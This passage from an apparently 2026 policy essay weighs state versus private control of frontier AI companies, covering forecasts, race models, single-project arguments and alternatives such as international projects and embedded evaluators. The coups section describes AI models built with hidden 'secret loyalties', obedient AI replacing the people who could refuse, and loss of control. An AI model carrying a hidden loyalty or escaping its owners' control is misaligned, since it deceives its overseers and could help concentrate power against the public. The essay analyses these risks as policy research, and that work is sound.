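Cheng and Katzke's forecast came closest to what happened. In 2026 the US government tested AI models before release, influenced who could use them, changed its contract terms with AI companies and discussed holding shares in the companies, but left their ownership unchanged. Triolo agrees that soft nationalization is "already underway" and that formal nationalization is not close.

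Cheng and Katzke's prediction succeeded partly because their term covers so much, from government contracts and incident reports to full control of a company's board. By that standard, Boeing and most banks are partly nationalized, and it is hard to imagine a year in which the prediction would have failed. Their more useful claim was that weaker measures would satisfy the government. This has held so far, but the government has not yet faced a company that it could neither persuade nor replace.

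Control has also been much more erratic than they expected, since they thought it would grow steadily as dangers grew. The White House cut its early-access period by two thirds before signing the order, lifted its restrictions on Fable after eighteen days, and lost one of its two court cases against Anthropic. Triolo's description of officials improvising from one crisis to the next fits 2026 better than steady growth does.

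The US government has not started the Commission's programme. The closest equivalent is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, whose founding order in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the mission applies AI to scientific research, with help from private companies, and does not aim to build AGI. American companies raised so much money on their own that they had little need for a public programme to fund the race.

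Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that national security officials would become closely involved once AI was good enough to alarm them, and that companies would cooperate "voluntarily" under pressure. So far, he has been wrong about the form government involvement would take, since the leading companies remain rivals, the government deliberately buys from several of them, and none has moved its research to a government site.

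His deadline is still one to two years away, and the trigger he relied on is becoming more plausible. In 2026 Washington responded to models that companies wanted to sell, and the planned sales gave it a natural occasion to intervene. If a company instead kept its best model to speed up its own research, there would be no such occasion, and under the voluntary framework officials would depend on the company to disclose the model. Officials who learned of it late would face two of Triolo's triggers at once, a dangerous ability and a loss of visibility, and would have to choose quickly between trusting the company and taking charge of it.

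## Whether state control would be better than private control

Officials who consider taking over an AI company need a reason to think they would run it better than its owners do. The fifth premise, that ownership or control is worth its cost and dangers, depends on this. A government can inspect a company, restrict its models or stop a training run without owning any of it, so anyone arguing for public ownership has to show that these powers would not be enough.

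### The case for taking charge

One argument for state control is that a private company should not hold a weapon. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls frontier AI a "weapon of mass destruction" and wants the US government to seize the companies without paying their owners. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. People outside the companies can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman also objects to a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Courts can still hold a company liable for smaller harms, but Ackerman has a point that a company should not decide how dangerous its own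 product must be before anyone can stop it.

The danger justifies public authority over the companies more clearly than it justifies confiscation. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might use the act to deny chips to every project except the government's own, though lawyers dispute this. Denying chips to the companies would not make the government their owner, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes property. The danger also doesn't show that officials would handle the weapon more carefully than the companies would. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on Claude.

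Governments can probably guard models better than companies can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model's weights. But a government could give that help to a company that stays private, by vetting its staff, sharing intelligence and setting security standards. State secrecy also sometimes fails. Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

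A third argument for state control is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Ackerman calls nationalization a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less confident that a state project would represent the public. He points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. The secrecy that protects a model from spies also makes its managers less accountable, because voters can't judge a project they have never heard of. The 96% of people who live outside the United States would also have no vote over an American project.

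Competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety. If the government merged them, the combined project might be able to slow down. How well this worked would depend on how China responded and what the project did with its power.

### Speed and talent

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes all public ownership of the AI industry, from small stakes to full nationalization. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work because many firms try different ones, whereas officials who part-own the industry would have to choose which firms and technical methods deserve support. He would instead deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

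Google's recovery with Gemini 4 is some evidence for Thierer's objection, since a government that chose one national champion earlier in the year might have dropped Google. But the objection applies much less to a passive 5% stake, which would not require officials to choose anything.

A state project might also lose researchers. Katzke and Futerman expect that it would need isolated computers and close surveillance to keep out spies, and that these conditions could deter some of the best people. Chinese officials seem to have a similar worry about taking over their country's laboratories.

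Someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome slower progress, and Thierer's argument does not address that view. Such a person would instead want to know whether rivals would slow down too.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how moving Western development of human-level AI into a single project would affect racing, security and power. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and are unsure of its conclusions.

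#### Racing

A single project would have no Western competitors, but its internal teams might still race one another. Regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. For example, researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, wrote the report that led to the Fable order.

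State control could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Merging the companies into one project would combine their chips and might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. If three companies with equal compute merged, the project would have three times as much compute as each had alone. That is equivalent to about seven months of progress if algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. The project could easily lose those months to bureaucracy or to the merger itself. China might also merge its companies, or try to slow America down by blockading Taiwan. Even with a large lead, the project would be hard to pause if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

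#### Security

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail than several companies do. If each of three companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen each year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 27%. A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance, and government protection might reduce it further. But the project would be a more valuable target, so China would try harder to steal the weights and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

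#### Power

A merger would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the president and the security agencies, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

The government could build in safeguards, for example by limiting the project to the main training and safety tests and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought considers such rules a weaker safeguard than competition, because whoever runs the project could later drop them, while rival companies can operate without the project's permission.

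#### The verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether a single project would be better. Their best guess is that it would be somewhat worse because it would concentrate power. They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support at least two.

They say they could be wrong if good security is possible only in a single project, if regulation fails to restrain competing companies, or if China has too few chips to respond. They also put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is much more likely could accept their reasoning and still prefer a merger if it reduced that risk.

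Events since then support both sides. Two of the authors' doubts about their own view have become more serious, because America has about five times China's computing power and Washington's rules for AI companies are still mostly voluntary. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it was a separate organization, and the Pentagon could not have done without Anthropic if it had no other suppliers.

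### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the danger of concentrated power in much more detail. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

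Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and employees to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Suppose an illegal plan needs 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 0.5%. If AI replaces all but three of them, and the AI obeys, that chance rises to 73%. A thousand copies of one model do not provide the same protection as a thousand people, because the copies will probably all give the same answer.

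Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. It could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities nobody else can match. These dangers take different forms in a company and in a government.

| | Head of an AI company | Head of a government |
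|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Commands the developer's staff, models and chips | Commands the armed forces and the civil service |
| Open loyalty | AI engineers follow any legal instruction from management | AI soldiers or officials put the leader's orders first |
| Secret loyalty | AI researchers build it into models that the army later buys | Needs help from inside the developer |
| Exclusive access | Uses unreleased models without safeguards | Demands the best models on grounds of national security |
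| Who might still stop it | Auditors, rival companies and customers | Courts, the legislature and suppliers |

**In a company,** the process could begin with an ordinary business decision. Management replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows all legal instructions. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but management thinks this would make it less productive. The chief executive later tells the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models help to design their successors, and eventually the army buys one. When the report appeared in 2025, models with hidden aims were crude and easy to detect, and making one took a lot of technical work. The report predicts that both limits will weaken once AI does most of the research.

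Some people have already stopped checking AI's work. The software firm that He and colleagues studied let AI take over much of its code review. That firm had no sinister purpose, but if a company reviewed its AI research the same way, fewer people could notice a hidden instruction.

A government leader would not need to hide much. During a crisis, an army might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state before anyone had settled which takes priority. Or a popular president might replace civil servants with AI that prioritizes presidential orders and does little to check whether they are legal. Officials might resign in protest, but AI could do their work. Because the president already has legitimate authority over these institutions, each step could look like an ordinary reform.

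A state-owned AI project would combine the two positions. The report imagines an American project in which the government owns everything, but its director still replaces the researchers with obedient AI, gives all later models a secret loyalty, and finally uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

A single national project would also create a single point of failure. If it supplied every ministry and military unit, a hidden loyalty or an accidental fault could affect them all at once, and perhaps nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to find it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They would avoid a single national project unless one were needed to reduce other risks.

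They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties, and to write limits into government contracts. The US government has adopted only part of this advice. The June memorandum directs agencies to buy from several companies, but it also bans suppliers from disabling their systems, which removes one of the few outside checks on a president who gives illegal orders. Limits built into the models could replace that check, if the government agreed to them.

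The report does not estimate how many leaders would attempt any of this, and its worst cases depend on robots far better than today's. Slow adoption would give courts and legislatures time to respond. The company version requires less new technology because it is mostly office work and programming.

### Why two states might race

A national project could also alarm other countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when fear of a rival makes a state speed up its AI development.

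Two states each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that puts less effort into safety. One of them will develop human-level AI first and gain *A*, while the other gains a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful state's chance falls to *x*. If one or both speed up, both suffer an expected harm, *c*, from accidents, misuse or war.

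Here are the results for *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, with a small harm and a large one. The American result comes first in each pair.

| Choices | Harm of 1 | Harm of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the United States speeds up | 7.4, 2.6 | 4.4, −0.4 |
| Only China speeds up | 2.6, 7.4 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| Both speed up | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

When the harm is 1, each state does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. They both end up with 5, although they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful is worth little because each side gains by breaking it. When the harm is 4, a state that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too, and speeds up only if it expects the rival to do so. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

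(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With these numbers, the left side is 2.4. A state that wants to escape the race can therefore try to reduce the winner's advantage, for example by promising to share the benefits, or try to persuade its rival that the harm would be greater than the rival thinks.

Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose repeatedly until someone develops human-level AI. Restraint is then easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. With a harm of 1 and a 10% chance of human-level AI in each round, a state that must keep the same pace throughout stays careful if doing so yields at least 0.16 more per round than speeding up. If the chance is 50%, careful development must yield at least 1.4 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as human-level AI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

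An essay called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) works out how likely a catastrophe has to be. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, that losing costs the same amount, and that losing control of the AI costs *D*. If *q* is the chance that the winner loses control, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when:

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control is below 10%. Several heads of AI companies have estimated the risk to be at least that high. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to race, because one cares more about winning.

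#### The Manhattan trap

The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but they argue that if both are true, racing would be extremely dangerous in three ways.

- **War.** China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded. To avoid this, America would have to keep the project secret, or China would have to believe that it could still win. Secrecy is unlikely for something so large, and if China thinks it can win, the race is too close for America to slow down for safety. If spies can steal the results, rivals will keep up. If they can't, rivals have more reason to attack.
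- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. To get that far ahead of everyone else, it would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **The end of democracy.** The few people who controlled such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, meaning the United States and China would both hold back if each could verify that the other was doing so. But trust would have to be high. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. For it to hold back, inspections would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence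 below 10%.

The paper is optimistic about inspections because it expects a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. This now seems doubtful, because Anthropic and OpenAI do their most advanced research with general models closely related to those they sell, on the same kinds of chips. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre but would have trouble telling whether they were being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

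James Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes also affect the argument that an AI race is a trap. If no AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, states would have less reason to race and less reason to attack the leader.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all make the conflict worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of weapons and AI with the wrong goals. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can help the two states cooperate, so its effect depends on what the players can gain and do in each round. All these models treat a country as one player,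 although American policy in 2026 came from the president, the Pentagon and several companies, which often disagreed.

The models give a government a reason to want authority over AI companies, because a company can't sign a treaty or admit foreign inspectors on its country's behalf. They give it much less reason to own them. A state could keep such a treaty if it could inspect its companies and stop a training run, and announcing a national project would give its rival new grounds to expect a race.

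### Alternatives to ownership

Several proposals would leave AI companies in private hands or share them among countries. They address different worries, so a government could adopt more than one.

| Proposal | What it would secure | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | A share of the profits, and perhaps votes, for foreigners | Access to models during a crisis |
| Amodei's legislation | Public power to stop dangerous training | Who gets the profits, and what other countries do |
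| Assessors inside companies | Early knowledge of unreleased models | Power to act on that knowledge |
| Joint international project | A say for every member country | Rivalry with outsiders, and control of the project itself |

#### Open global investment

Bostrom would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop human-level AI. A single country, even a rival of the United States, might hold up to 20% of a company. The US government could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could put some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

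He hopes that investors in many countries would defend the company's property rights, and that a rival that owned part of the winner would have less reason to race. He also thinks the result would be fairer than an American state project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. If all Americans owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the figure would be about 0.96.

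This compares the ownership of existing shares with an imagined project, and both figures show extreme inequality. Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares, some of which could go to the founders, carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company in special shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders have little reason to agree.

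Shares in foreign AI companies would be a useful hedge for a country such as Sweden, since the companies' profits might rise as its own office workers lost income. But owning shares would not have kept Fable running in June. The US government would also have to bind future governments never to seize a company, and such a promise is least reliable in an emergency, which is what investors want it for.

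#### Amodei's legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed rules for frontier developers. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test the models and allow evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

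The waiting period would apply even to a model that a company never meant to sell, which the present voluntary system could miss. However, China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind American models, so an American company that was delayed up to 90 days with each big advance might lose much of its lead unless Chinese developers waited too.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the rules would serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford assessments that would ruin a start-up, and a company that is ahead may benefit if everyone has to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which makes the suspicion reasonable. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training,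 a serious drawback for the company if its aim were to keep out competitors. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having someone other than the companies choose the testers.

#### Assessors inside companies

Companies have started to admit outside assessors without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR employees had access much like that of Anthropic's staff. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information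 and ask for delays.

These assessors can see models that the public can't, so they might discover a dangerous ability or a secret loyalty before a release, but they can only report it. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can punish a bank, they were invited by the AI companies, which could presumably stop inviting them. The published evidence can also be limited, as it was after Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Amodei's legislation would make evaluators compulsory. A government could also require that it receive full reports of serious dangers, including anything the company had cut from the public version.

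#### A joint international project

Several countries could instead develop human-level AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the arguments for this and drafts a treaty. In a Forethought interview, Rose Hadshar discusses a model based on Intelsat, the consortium of countries that launched the first global network of communications satellites. This model would treat AI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment. Intelsat gave larger investors more votes, so a similar AI project could let the United States lead while giving its partners a legal say in decisions.

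This would give allies a vote on who may use the system, which neither rented access nor ordinary shares provide. But the US government has little reason to offer it while American companies are ahead. Bostrom adds that international organizations are often slow and that none runs a frontier AI project.

The hardest choice is which countries to include. A project of American allies would not end the race with China and might intensify it. If China joined, the two main rivals would have less reason to race, but there might be no independent developer left to check the project's work. Its director could then be in the position that Davidson and colleagues fear most, though answering to several governments rather than one. Disagreements among those governments would slow progress but offer some protection against anyone trying to seize control.
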